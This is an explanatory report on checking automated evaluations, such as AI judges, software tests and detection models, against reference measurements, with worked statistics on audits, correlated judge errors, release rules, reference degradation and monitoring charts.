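Suppose raters give the right yes-or-no label 90% of the time, a model gives it 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The model and the raters then agree on 86% of cases, so the model appears to be 86% accurate when scored against the raters' labels. A model that copied every rater label, including the mistakes, would score 100% but be only 90% accurate.

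This is a good reason to find a better reference than the raters, as Bing did by asking searchers about their own searches. Clarke and Dietz argue that a gold standard must come from people, because only people can determine whether a result is useful to them. That argument supports judgments from the person who made the search more strongly than judgments from a paid rater, who has to guess what that person wanted.

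A better reference also needs maintenance. The Bing team had to build harder test sets as models improved, because the old ones could no longer distinguish between the models. The team also acknowledges that a misleading caption can sway a searcher. Bing's claim is about labeling web pages, which suits language models well because they learn from web text, so it would be weak evidence that a model can replace raters in a specialist field.

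### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests look more objective than a judge's opinion. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a fix for each issue, and tests check whether it works.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared those tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. The fixes came from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three older versions of Claude. The maintainers would not have accepted about half of the fixes that passed the tests.

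METR adjusted that estimate for inconsistency among the maintainers. It gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. It therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

The maintainers rejected some fixes for poor style and others because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem. METR cautions that the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human developer usually would, and that better instructions might prevent many of the rejections. Models newer than Sonnet 4.5 might also do better. But the study shows that a pass rate on these tests doesn't measure the share of fixes a project would use.

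Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because they were written to check one particular change and may fail a different solution that is equally valid. To check for this, METR had maintainers review 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected fix for only one issue. A company can find such errors only if it also reviews some of the fixes that failed.

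### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers often use several AI judges and trust a verdict more when they agree. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much evidence this agreement provides. They gave judges pairs of responses from datasets that record which response is better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs in the main test. But they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

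If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The three judges were worth about 1.4, and ten judges based on smaller open-weight models, with a correlation of 0.21, were worth about 3.5. A majority vote of the three leading judges was right 93% of the time, compared with 92% for the average judge. On a second dataset, about safety, the vote was right 68% of the time and the average judge 71%.

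Using judges from different companies didn't help much, since the correlation between leading judges was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 within one. Six leading judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five open-weight judges raised that to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges' errors also correlated with those of another kind of automated grader. The LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such grader.

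Counting votes as if they were independent can also make a chance difference look real. If ten judges each compare two systems on the same 100 pairs of responses, they cast 1,000 votes, but there are still only 100 pairs. In one set of repeated comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, treating the votes as independent gave a statistically significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% when each pair counted as a single observation.

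Shared errors also distort the scores. Kim and colleagues, who measured how often models give the same wrong answer, found that a judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. It understates the accuracy of stronger models because it marks their correct answers wrong when its own answer is wrong.

### How many human labels a judge can save

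*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how badly this can affect a ranking. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and several new models get everything right that the judge does, plus some extra questions. The judge marks every extra correct answer as wrong, so the whole ranking is reversed, with the best model last.

Developers can correct the judge with a random sample of human labels, using the difference estimator or its refined version. The question is how many human labels they then need. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no marks, no unbiased method can reduce the number by more than a factor of

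1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. They also prove that ρ² can't exceed a half if the judge's marks are right no more often than the model's answers. Such a judge can therefore save at most half the labels, however many answers it grades.

For example, suppose a new model answers 90% of questions correctly, and the judge's marks are also right 90% of the time. The judge can mark a correct answer wrong or a wrong answer correct, and the saving depends on the mix of these two mistakes.

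| The judge's mistakes, per 1,000 answers | ρ² | Human labels needed to match 1,000 without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 right answers marked wrong | 0.44 | about 560 |
| 50 right answers marked wrong, 50 wrong answers marked right | 0.20 | about 800 |
| 100 wrong answers marked right | 0 | 1,000 |

In the first row, the judge finds all 100 wrong answers, but half of the answers it marks wrong are right. If the model's error rate is e and the judge makes as many mistakes as the model, all of them right answers marked wrong, then ρ² = (1 − 2e)/(2(1 − e)), which approaches 1/2 as the model improves but never reaches it. In the last row, the judge is useless because it passes every answer, even though it agrees with the truth 90% of the time.

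A high agreement rate is poor evidence that an AI judge can evaluate models. With 85% agreement, a judge's uncorrected scores are guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if the models' true scores differ by more than 30 percentage points. Leading models often differ by only one or two points.

The limit is less strict when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. If it makes half as many, the greatest possible saving is a factor of four. A judge may make fewer mistakes when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a leading model grades an older or cheaper one. Choosing which answers people label, instead of sampling uniformly, may also help a little. In Dorner and colleagues' main experiments, however, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

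### From a better score to a better result for users

Even a perfect judge of quality may not predict what happens when users get a new version. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, asks what evidence a company would need to release a change without an A/B test. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, distinguishes four claims that people make when they call an automated evaluation valid:

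| Level | Claim | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The judge grades individual outputs as people do | Agreement with human labels |
| System | The evaluation ranks different models as people do | Benchmark scores compared with people's preferences |
| User | A change affects each user's outcome only through the score | Score and outcome measured for the same users |
| Change | Changes that improve the score also improve users' results | Many past changes, each with an evaluation and an A/B test |

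Whether to release a change depends on the last claim, which the others don't imply. Suppose a company runs an AI support agent and wants it to solve more customers' problems. An AI judge grades each reply as correct or incorrect, and its grades always match those of human experts. A new prompt makes more replies correct but also makes them twice as long, so some customers give up and ask for a person. The score rises while the agent solves fewer problems, even though the judge graded every reply correctly.

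The company therefore has to look at past changes and see whether those with larger gains in the score had larger gains for users. Both gains are measured with error, which can hide a strong relationship. In Schultzberg's example, the true squared correlation is 0.6, meaning that changes in the score explain 60% of the variation in the effects on users. But only 80% of the variation in the measured score changes is real, and only 50% of the variation in the A/B results. The squared correlation in the company's records is then

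0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24.

The company can correct for this by subtracting the known measurement error from the variation in each set of results. In simulations with 200 past changes, the correction removed most of the bias, though individual estimates were still rough.

The correction can also make a weak evaluation look strong. If the judge grades the same conversations that the A/B test measures, the two sets of errors may be correlated, and in one simulation a true value of 0.6 appeared as 0.98. Mixing different kinds of change can also mislead. If model upgrades have large average effects on both the score and users, and prompt edits have small ones, the combined records can show a squared correlation of 0.81 even when the score does not predict the effect on users within either group.

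A judge that treats the old and new versions differently causes a separate problem. Suppose an update raises the share of correct replies from 63% to 65%. The judge passes 5% of incorrect replies from either version, but it passes 90% of the old version's correct replies and only 87% of the new one's, perhaps because of the new style. The pass rate then falls by a quarter of a percentage point, although the agent has improved. Grading more replies makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. The company can find the problem by having people label a sample of replies from both versions.

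### A rule for releasing changes without a user test

Schultzberg turns the relationship between scores and user results into a rule with three outcomes. The company ships a change if the chance that it fails to help users is at most some limit, such as 10%. It kills the change if the chance that it helps is at most 10%, and runs an A/B test on everything else. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the expected effect on users of a change that moves the score by x is

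m(x) = average effect on users + slope × (x − average change in score),

and the chance that the change fails to help is Φ(−m(x)/√v). Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and v is the variance in users' results that the score can't predict. For the support agent, the averages are 0.05 and 0.5 percentage points, the slope is about 0.093 and √v is about 0.22 points.

| Change in the score | Expected change in problems solved | Chance that it fails to help | Decision |
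|---|---|---|---|
| −4 points | −0.37 points | 96% | Kill |
| 0 | about 0 | 49% | Test |
| +2 points | +0.19 points | 19% | Test |
| +4 points | +0.38 points | 4% | Ship |

The company ships changes that gain at least 2.94 points and rejects those that lose at least 3.02. This rule decides about 20% of changes. The other 80% still need an A/B test, even though the true squared correlation is fairly strong, at 0.6. Only about 5% of the shipped changes fail to help, because most shipped changes score well above the threshold. Developers who keep adjusting a prompt until it barely passes will lose that margin.

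In practice the company has to estimate the relationship from its own records, which adds risk. With a limit of 5%, a fifth of simulated companies with 100 past changes ended up with a rule that broke the limit, compared with 6% of those with 400 past changes. The rule also assumes that the next change resembles the past ones, which is doubtful for a new kind of model.

Schultzberg tried the method on data from Upworthy, a website that tested alternative headlines on its readers. GPT-4o-mini rated from 0 to 100 how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. Across 183 changes of headline, the corrected squared correlation was only 0.023. Measurement error doesn't explain the low correlation, since 93% of the variation in ratings and 74% of that in clicks was real. To ship a headline without a user test, the rule would have required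 a gain of 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes would have needed a test.

This result is weak evidence against LLM judges in general. A clear headline may get fewer clicks because it leaves less to find out, and a judge asked to predict clicks might have done better. The result is more useful as a test of the rule, since nothing shipped under it when the score had little connection with the outcome.

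### Keeping some user tests once the rule is in force

Once a company adopts the rule, it stops running A/B tests on the changes it uses the rule to ship or drop. It has the same problem as the payment company that never sees what would have happened to blocked payments. Schultzberg proves that the remaining A/B tests are consistent with any failure rate from 0% to 100% among the shipped changes.

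The remedy is to A/B test a random share of the changes the rule would ship and compare the results with the rule's predictions. For the support agent, these audited changes should raise the share of problems solved by 0.38 percentage points on average. If they consistently do worse, the company goes back to testing every change. It can also audit a share of the changes the rule rejects, to find out whether good ones are being discarded.

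Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes in each round. From the seventh round, large gains in the score began to help users less and eventually harmed them, as might happen if developers learned to raise the judge's score without improving the product. Without audits, the company kept shipping about 19 changes a round, about 6 of them harmful. Monitoring the A/B tests that the rule still required detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

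Auditing 40% of shipped changes, or about eight a round, detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically three or four rounds after it began. This reduced harmful changes shipped from 59 to 23 per simulation. The audits raised a false alarm before the problem began in 2.5% of simulations.

A 40% audit rate eliminates much of the saving, and Schultzberg leaves open how to choose the best rate. A company that ships many changes can audit a smaller share and still collect results quickly. The audits needn't delay a release, because the company can give most users the new version at once and keep a small random group on the old one until the results are in.

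## Keeping the reference measurement accurate

The calculations for the water utility's audits assumed that cultures always give the right result. But a laboratory that used to culture 50,000 samples a year and now cultures 2,500 may become less accurate. Its mistakes can then make a good model look bad or hide a bad model's faults.

### How reference errors distort an audit

The utility's yearly audit of 1,000 unflagged samples finds about 2 misses in a normal year and about 8 with the new contaminant, and the alarm sounds at 6. If the laboratory wrongly reports contamination in 0.5% of clean samples, it adds about 5 false misses to the 2 real ones, which is enough to set off the alarm in a normal year. Scaling those 7 misses up to all the unflagged samples gives an estimate of 340 misses when the true figure is 100, so the model appears to catch 73% of contamination when it catches 90%.

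| Laboratory's errors | Misses reported in a normal year | Misses reported with the new contaminant | False alarm in a normal year | Chance of catching the contaminant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 2% | 83% |
| Calls 0.5% of clean samples contaminated | 7 | 13 | 71% | 99% |
| Overlooks 20% of contaminated samples | 1.6 | 6.6 | 0.7% | 65% |
| Overlooks half of contaminated samples | 1 | 4 | under 0.1% | 23% |

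False positives would set off the alarm in most years, so the utility would probably look for the cause. Overlooked contamination is harder to notice because it makes the model look better. Tax authorities have the same difficulty with income that their examiners miss.

The utility can correct the miss rate if it knows the laboratory's error rates. If f is the share of clean samples the laboratory calls contaminated, and s is the share of contaminated samples it detects, the true miss rate is

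(reported rate − f) / (s − f).

With a reported rate of 0.7%, f = 0.5% and s = 100%, this gives a miss rate of 0.2%. But if f is really 0.3%, the true miss rate is 0.4%, twice as high. Estimating f to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 19,000 samples known to be clean.

It's much cheaper to collect two bottles each time and culture the second only when the first is positive. This takes about 7 extra cultures a year and removes nearly all the false misses, provided that whatever spoiled the first bottle didn't also spoil the second. This method can't find contamination that the first culture failed to detect, so the utility also has to check some of the negative results.

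### How a reference gets worse

| Problem | How it shows | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lose practice | They overlook more samples known to be contaminated | A minimum caseload, and practice on old cases with known answers |
| Staff see the model's answer first | They agree with the model more often when they can see its output | Recording the reading before anyone reveals the output |
| Too few staff remain | Results arrive late, and one person's habits affect most of the audit | Several trained readers who take turns, and a second reading of some cases |
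| Instruments drift | Readings of a fixed standard change over time | Regular calibration, and exchanging samples with another laboratory |

Sharing the remaining work among fewer technicians gives each more practice but makes the audit depend more on each of them. If ten technicians each used to read 5,000 culture plates a year, they would now read 250 each. Two technicians could read 1,250 each, but the audit would then depend heavily on both. With three or four, each would read about 600 to 800, and one could fall ill without stopping the work. Minimum workloads have precedents, such as the US mammography rule that doctors must read at least 960 examinations every two years to stay qualified.

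A technician also needs to see enough contaminated samples to stay familiar with what contamination looks like. If she read only the audited unflagged samples, she would see about two contaminated ones a year. Mixing in the 1,500 flagged samples raises that to about 900.

Two technicians can read the same 200 plates without seeing each other's results. If they agreed on 196 plates last year and 188 this year, at least one of them has probably changed how she reads. Agreement is weaker evidence that their readings are correct, because both may overlook the same faint growth.

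### Colonoscopists after the arrival of AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). After that, the software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

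The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

If the drop reflects lost skill, it also shows how a model can look better because the reference it is compared with has got worse. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. This was about 3 percentage points higher than the same doctors' rate without it in the same months, but about 3 points lower than their rate before it was introduced.

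A change in the patients would also explain why both figures were below the earlier one. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The effect remained after adjusting for age and sex, though the patients may have differed in other ways.

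Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the paper doesn't make clear whether all the later patients without AI had been assigned at random. The paper also lacks data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel. A slightly faster examination could lower detection without any loss of skill.

A larger Japanese study found that detection without AI held steady over time, and that doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 patients from 2021 to 2023 at one centre, which had the AI software in half of its examination rooms.

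*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, notes that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without the software. The rate for invasive cancer was more than double the rate in the rooms with it. The letter suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths. This is a possible harm from using the software, not evidence that doctors lost skill. A reference check should therefore count the findings that matter most as well as the total.

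The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to medical AI in only one study, the Polish one, so the risk is plausible but far from established. Yuichi Mori, one of the Polish study's authors, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". Minimum caseloads and rotation are sensible precautions, but an organisation should test its readers regularly rather than assume these measures work.

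### Readers who see the model's answer

Stronger evidence shows that a wrong suggestion can sway a reader. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

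An audit is meant to find the model's mistakes, and those are the cases where this effect is most likely to distort it. If technicians can see the model's output and accept it for half the contaminated samples the model missed, the chance of catching the new contaminant falls from 83% to 23%, as in the last row of the first table.

Hiding the output may not be enough. Budzyń and colleagues cite another mammography experiment, in which readers detected significantly less when they expected computer support. The technicians should therefore know that no software will correct what they overlook.

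### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test uses a case whose true answer someone fixed in advance. The utility could ask an outside microbiologist to add bacteria to 50 bottles of clean water a year and send them to its laboratory under ordinary labels. If the technicians detect bacteria in 45, the laboratory's estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval of 79% to 96%. Sterile bottles are less informative, because a laboratory that wrongly reports contamination in 0.5% of clean samples has a 78% chance of getting 50 sterile bottles right.

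The test bottles have to resemble real samples. A heavy dose of bacteria is easier to detect than a trace, and technicians may take extra care if they recognise a test. The bottles also cover only the kinds of contamination the microbiologist thought to include.

The same method can test a model. For example, a hospital can test an AI scribe by writing and recording a simulated consultation. The script then serves as the reference, even if the software erases its audio.

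Supply Ontario, the Ontario government's procurement agency, tested AI scribes this way while choosing vendors for an approved list that took effect in April 2025. It gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals from two health agencies, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, judged the notes the products generated. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, published on May 12, 2026, reviewed the results.

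All 20 approved products made errors. Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the recordings. Accuracy counted for only 4% of a vendor's score, so a product could score zero on it and still win approval.

Two recordings are too few to estimate how often any product makes mistakes. Since all the vendors used the same recordings, the 12 wrong drugs may partly reflect one name that was hard to hear. The test could also have made the products look better than they are, because vendors generated the notes on their own premises. They had to sign a statement that the notes were unedited, but they could have processed each recording several times and submitted the best result.

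The findings may not reflect how today's scribes perform, because the tests took place more than a year before the report appeared and vendors update their software often. That doesn't show that newer versions are better, but Supply Ontario could find out by running the original recordings and some new ones through the current versions itself. It should keep the new recordings secret, since vendors may have tuned their products to the old ones.

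Supply Ontario did not use this defence in its published responses to the report. It agreed to set minimum scores in future and to consider live demonstrations, but rejected a recommendation to give accuracy and security more weight.

The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, considers the errors a manageable risk if purchasing is disciplined and people review the notes. Managing the risk this way depends heavily on the review, but the Auditor General found that doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had checked a note.

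### Checking emissions software against an instrument

US emissions rules are an example of a permanent schedule of checks. Some factories and power plants estimate their pollution with software that uses readings such as temperature and fuel flow, instead of continuously measuring the gas in the chimney. Operators who use this software to show they comply with certain federal limits must follow the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Performance Specification 16* (2017).

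Before relying on the software, an operator compares it with a physical reference method at low, medium and high output. This takes at least 9 test runs if the software only reports excess emissions, and 27 if it has to show continual compliance. Once a year the operator repeats the comparison with at least 9 runs at normal output. In the other three quarters, it makes a shorter check of at least three half-hour measurements, using a portable analyser or the reference method. According to the EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for PS 16* (2016), the same sliding scale applies to the quarterly and yearly tests:

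| Concentration | Largest difference allowed |
|---|---|
| Above 100 parts per million (ppm) | 10% |
| 10 to 100 ppm | 20% |
| Below 10 ppm | 2 ppm |

For concentrations above 10 ppm, the yearly test also adds a margin for uncertainty. If d is the average difference between software and instrument, S is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of runs, the result is

(|d| + t × S/√n) / average instrument reading,

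where t is 2.306 for nine runs. Suppose the instrument averages 150 ppm, the software reads 6 ppm lower on average and S is 9 ppm. The result is (6 + 6.9)/150, or 8.6%, and the software passes. If it reads 9 ppm lower, the result is 10.6% and it fails. The quarterly check has no such margin, so the same 9 ppm error would count as 6% and pass.

Software that fails must be certified again within 60 operating days or 180 calendar days, whichever comes first. Software that passes every check for a year, and then the next yearly test, needs only one mid-year check instead of quarterly ones until it fails. The operator must also check the sensors daily. Readings taken in conditions outside the range of the software's development data aren't valid.

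The instrument needs checks too. Under the EPA's standard instrument method for nitrogen oxides, testers check the analyser before and after each run by measuring gas of a known concentration.

The schedule has weaknesses as an audit. Nine runs of the minimum 21 minutes cover about three hours of a year's operation, and the rule specifies the quarter but not the day, so an operator could test when the plant is running smoothly. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the test dates at random. The operator may also carry out extra runs and leave up to three out of the calculation, though it must report them all.

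### When the model is more accurate than the reference

When a model and an expert disagree, the expert may be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. The researchers at first thought the best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had made errors on several problems. When they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The agent's answer was correct in every one of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

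Grading the agent against the original solutions would have marked correct answers as wrong. Even so, re-examining only the answers that differed from those solutions, a method called discrepant resolution, misses any errors that the agent and the solutions share. Two independent solvers are unlikely to reach the same wrong answer by chance, because the answers were numbers that are hard to guess. But some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so their solutions were not always independent of AI.

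In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, by Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), physicists examined 308 apparent errors, mainly by GPT-5.6-Sol, on six sets of physics questions. They attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference solutions, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. One automated grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference solution was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity. On four of the six sets, reviewers looked only at questions the model had failed on every attempt, so they would have missed faulty reference solutions that the model happened to match.

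### Settling disputes

Ansari and colleagues' reviewers worked in an order worth copying. They first decided whether the question had a single answer and whether the reference solution was correct, and only then judged the model's answer. The official solutions for the CritPt set were unavailable, so the reviewers derived their own. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 83% against their solutions on 56 of the unaltered questions, compared with a published score of 32% on all 70.

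Reviewers should also not know which answer came from the model and which from the expert, so that they can't defer to either. They need the option of deciding that both are wrong. In a laboratory, disputes should be settled using a method with different weaknesses from the original. For the A-Lab's disputed crystals, for example, more X-ray patterns of the same kind would not have helped. If a case can't be settled, the organisation can report the model's accuracy twice, counting the model as right in one figure and wrong in the other, as the FDA suggests for unclear results.

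When results are yes-or-no, reviewers can find out whether a model or an expert is more accurate by checking only the cases where the two disagree. Suppose they disagree on 50 of 1,000 cases, and reviewers find the model right in 35 and the expert right in 15. The model then made 20 fewer errors than the expert. Any errors they share add equally to both totals, so the difference stays the same. To find out how accurate each of them is, the reviewers also need to check a random sample of the cases where they agree.

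A reference can remain useful even after the model becomes more accurate than it. Suppose the model is wrong on 1% of cases, the expert providing the reference is wrong on 5%, and their errors are independent. The expert will then disagree with the model on 95% of the model's errors. In 1,000 cases there would be about 59 disagreements, of which only 9 or 10 would be the model's mistakes, so reviewers would have to settle about six disagreements for every model error they find.

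## Acting on audit results and bringing the old method back

In 2025 NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI systems already in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was once monitoring had found an anomaly. The water utility should write its plan before the switch, because after a bad audit result every response costs somebody money, and the people who would pay have a reason to call the result a fluke.

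### What to agree in advance

The plan might look like this. The audit chart in the first column is a running score that rises as misses accumulate.

| Trigger | Response | Who orders it |
|---|---|---|
| The audit chart reaches 2 | Check the laboratory with known-answer tests, within two weeks | Laboratory manager |
| The chart reaches 3 | Culture 1,000 extra unflagged samples, chosen at random, over four weeks | Head of water quality |
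| At least 5 of those are contaminated, or doctors trace an illness to the water | Go back to culturing every sample in the affected area | Head of water quality, or the manager on duty |

Checking the laboratory first makes sense because its false positives look like the model's misses. The deadline keeps anyone from using the check to put off bad news.

The head of water quality should get the audit results at the same time as the team that runs the model. Whoever can suspend the model shouldn't need permission from the manager whose budget benefits from it. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, written for banks, says such a person needs expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get things changed. Restarting the model should be harder than stopping it, and could require a new silent run.

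The plan also has to cover decisions already made. Customers have drunk the water, but the utility can still find out who received contaminated water if it froze a filter from every sample. In a quarter, the unflagged samples produce about 12,100 filters. If the laboratory tests them in pools of ten, and 0.8% are contaminated, about 8% of the pools will be positive. Retesting the filters in those pools individually brings the total to about 2,200 tests. Pooling works only if the test can still detect one contaminated filter among ten. A lender could similarly reopen refused applications if it had recorded which version of the model was used for each one.

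### A chart that adds up small increases

A slow rise in misses may never produce one alarming quarter. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, carries evidence over from one quarter to the next. If x is the number of misses found this quarter, the new score is

S = max(0, previous S + x − k).

The allowance k lies between the number of misses expected in normal times and the number the utility wants to detect, which are 0.5 and 2 for its quarterly batches of 250 cultures. The standard choice of k for counts like these is (2 − 0.5)/ln(2/0.5), or about 1.1, which the utility can round to 1. Quarters with fewer than k misses lower the score, but never below zero, so a long good record can't offset later misses.

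Suppose the contaminant spreads gradually, and the expected number of misses rises from 0.5 to 2 over eight quarters. The audits might go like this:

| Quarter | Misses found | Misses minus 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | +1 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | +1 | 3 |

The laboratory check starts after the seventh quarter and the extra cultures after the eighth. A rule that requires three misses in a single quarter never triggers. A running total of the last four quarters, with an alarm at 6, would also trigger in the eighth, but it leaves out anything more than a year old. The CUSUM also gives a rough start date for the problem. Its score was last zero in the second quarter, so the utility should test frozen filters back to about the third.

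Other runs of luck would give other results, so it's fairer to compare the rules on their average performance:

| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Chance of catching the slow rise within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more misses in one quarter | 16 years | 76% |
| 4 or more misses in one quarter | about 130 years | 39% |
| CUSUM, alarm at 3 | 38 years | 73% |

The CUSUM catches the slow rise almost as often as the more sensitive single-quarter rule, with fewer than half the false alarms. It is slower when the contaminant arrives all at once, with a 15% chance of raising an alarm in the first quarter, compared with 34% for the rule of three misses.

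### Choosing a response

When the alarm sounds, 1,000 cultures from the last four quarters have revealed 6 misses. That suggests the model is missing about 290 contaminated samples a year, with a 95% interval from about 110 to 630. The utility doesn't yet know where the missed samples are or why the model misses them, so it orders extra cultures first.

Suppose these show that the model now misses 400 a year, and that the 300 new cases are all in the eastern of the utility's two equal districts. The options then compare as follows:

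| Response | Extra cultures a year | Missed contamination it would find, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Double the random audit | 1,000 | about 8 |
| Lower the threshold so that the model flags 2,500 more samples | 2,500 | about 75 |
| Use the model only in the west | about 24,000 | about 350 |
| Culture everything again | about 47,500 | 400 |

A larger audit protects almost nobody directly. It is worth paying for while the utility is still working out what has gone wrong.

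Lowering the threshold is a form of recalibration. Recalibration works when the model still ranks samples correctly but its threshold is wrong, which could happen if a sensor started to read low. Here, a lower threshold would find about 60 of the 100 ordinary misses but only about 15 of the 300 new ones. The Federal Reserve's guidance lists adjustment, recalibration and redevelopment as possible responses to persistent errors. Redevelopment would help the utility only if it bought sensors that respond to the contaminant.

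Restricting the model to the west is probably the best choice in this example. It finds most of the missed contamination for half the cost of a full return to cultures. It depends on the problem staying in the east, though, so the utility has to keep auditing the west. The utility can also leave the model on in the east, because cultures take about a day and the model can warn customers sooner about the kinds of contamination it does detect.

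### Keeping a return possible

If three of the laboratory's ten technicians remain, they can read 15,000 plates a year at their old pace. Restricting the model to the west would require about 26,000 cultures in all, which is work for five or six people. The utility can't carry out this part of its plan unless it has arranged help in advance.

The utility therefore needs a contract with an outside laboratory that specifies how many samples the laboratory will accept each week and how soon it will start. It also needs working incubators, supplies that haven't expired and written procedures that someone has followed recently. To test all of this, the utility could hold a rehearsal once a year, culturing all of its roughly 960 samples in a randomly chosen week. This would also show every miss from that week that a culture can detect.

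At an assumed $30 per culture, the old programme cost $1.5 million a year and the reduced one costs $75,000. The rehearsal would cost about $29,000. If the standby contract costs another $60,000, the two together would use about 6% of the saving.

The OCC (2026), which supervises US national banks, includes this kind of capacity in its framework for examining banks' use of AI. Under resilience, the framework lists the ability to detect, contain and recover from a failure "while continuing critical business processes".

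Florida paid to bring back paper ballots in counties that had replaced them with touchscreen voting machines. In November 2006, about 18,000 ballots in Sarasota County recorded no vote in a race for Congress that was decided by 369 votes. The machines had kept no paper record to recount. Later tests found no fault in them. A confusing screen layout may have been the cause, but nobody could recover what the voters had intended. In 2007 the state voted to spend about $28 million on returning 15 counties to paper ballots read by scanners, in time for the 2008 presidential election. It could move quickly partly because its other 52 counties already used scanners, so suppliers, procedures and experienced staff were available.

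### Why audit budgets shrink

The utility's random audit of 1,000 unflagged samples has a visible cost of $30,000 a year, and in a good year it finds two misses. After five good years, a manager can point to $150,000 spent on confirming that the model works. If she is also responsible for the model, the audit reduces the savings she reports, and the only news she can get from it is bad.

Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops complained of similar pressures: the cost of thorough monitoring, competition that rewards moving fast, and customers who won't pay for monitoring as an extra feature. One participant asked how far anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance.

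Cutting the audit sample also does damage that doesn't show up in the audit's results. The table shows the effect of shrinking the sample while holding the yearly false-alarm rate at about 2%.

| Unflagged samples cultured a year | Cost | Alarm sounds at | Chance of catching the new contaminant within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $30,000 | 6 misses | 83% |
| 500 | $15,000 | 4 misses | 59% |
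| 250 | $7,500 | 3 misses | 34% |

The smaller audits find fewer misses, so a careless reader may think the model has improved. The utility can show the loss by publishing the last column next to each year's result.

### Protecting the audit

The simplest protection is to fund the audit separately. When the utility approves the switch, it can set aside 2% of the expected savings for random audits and give that budget to the head of water quality. Cutting the budget should require approval from the people who approved the switch.

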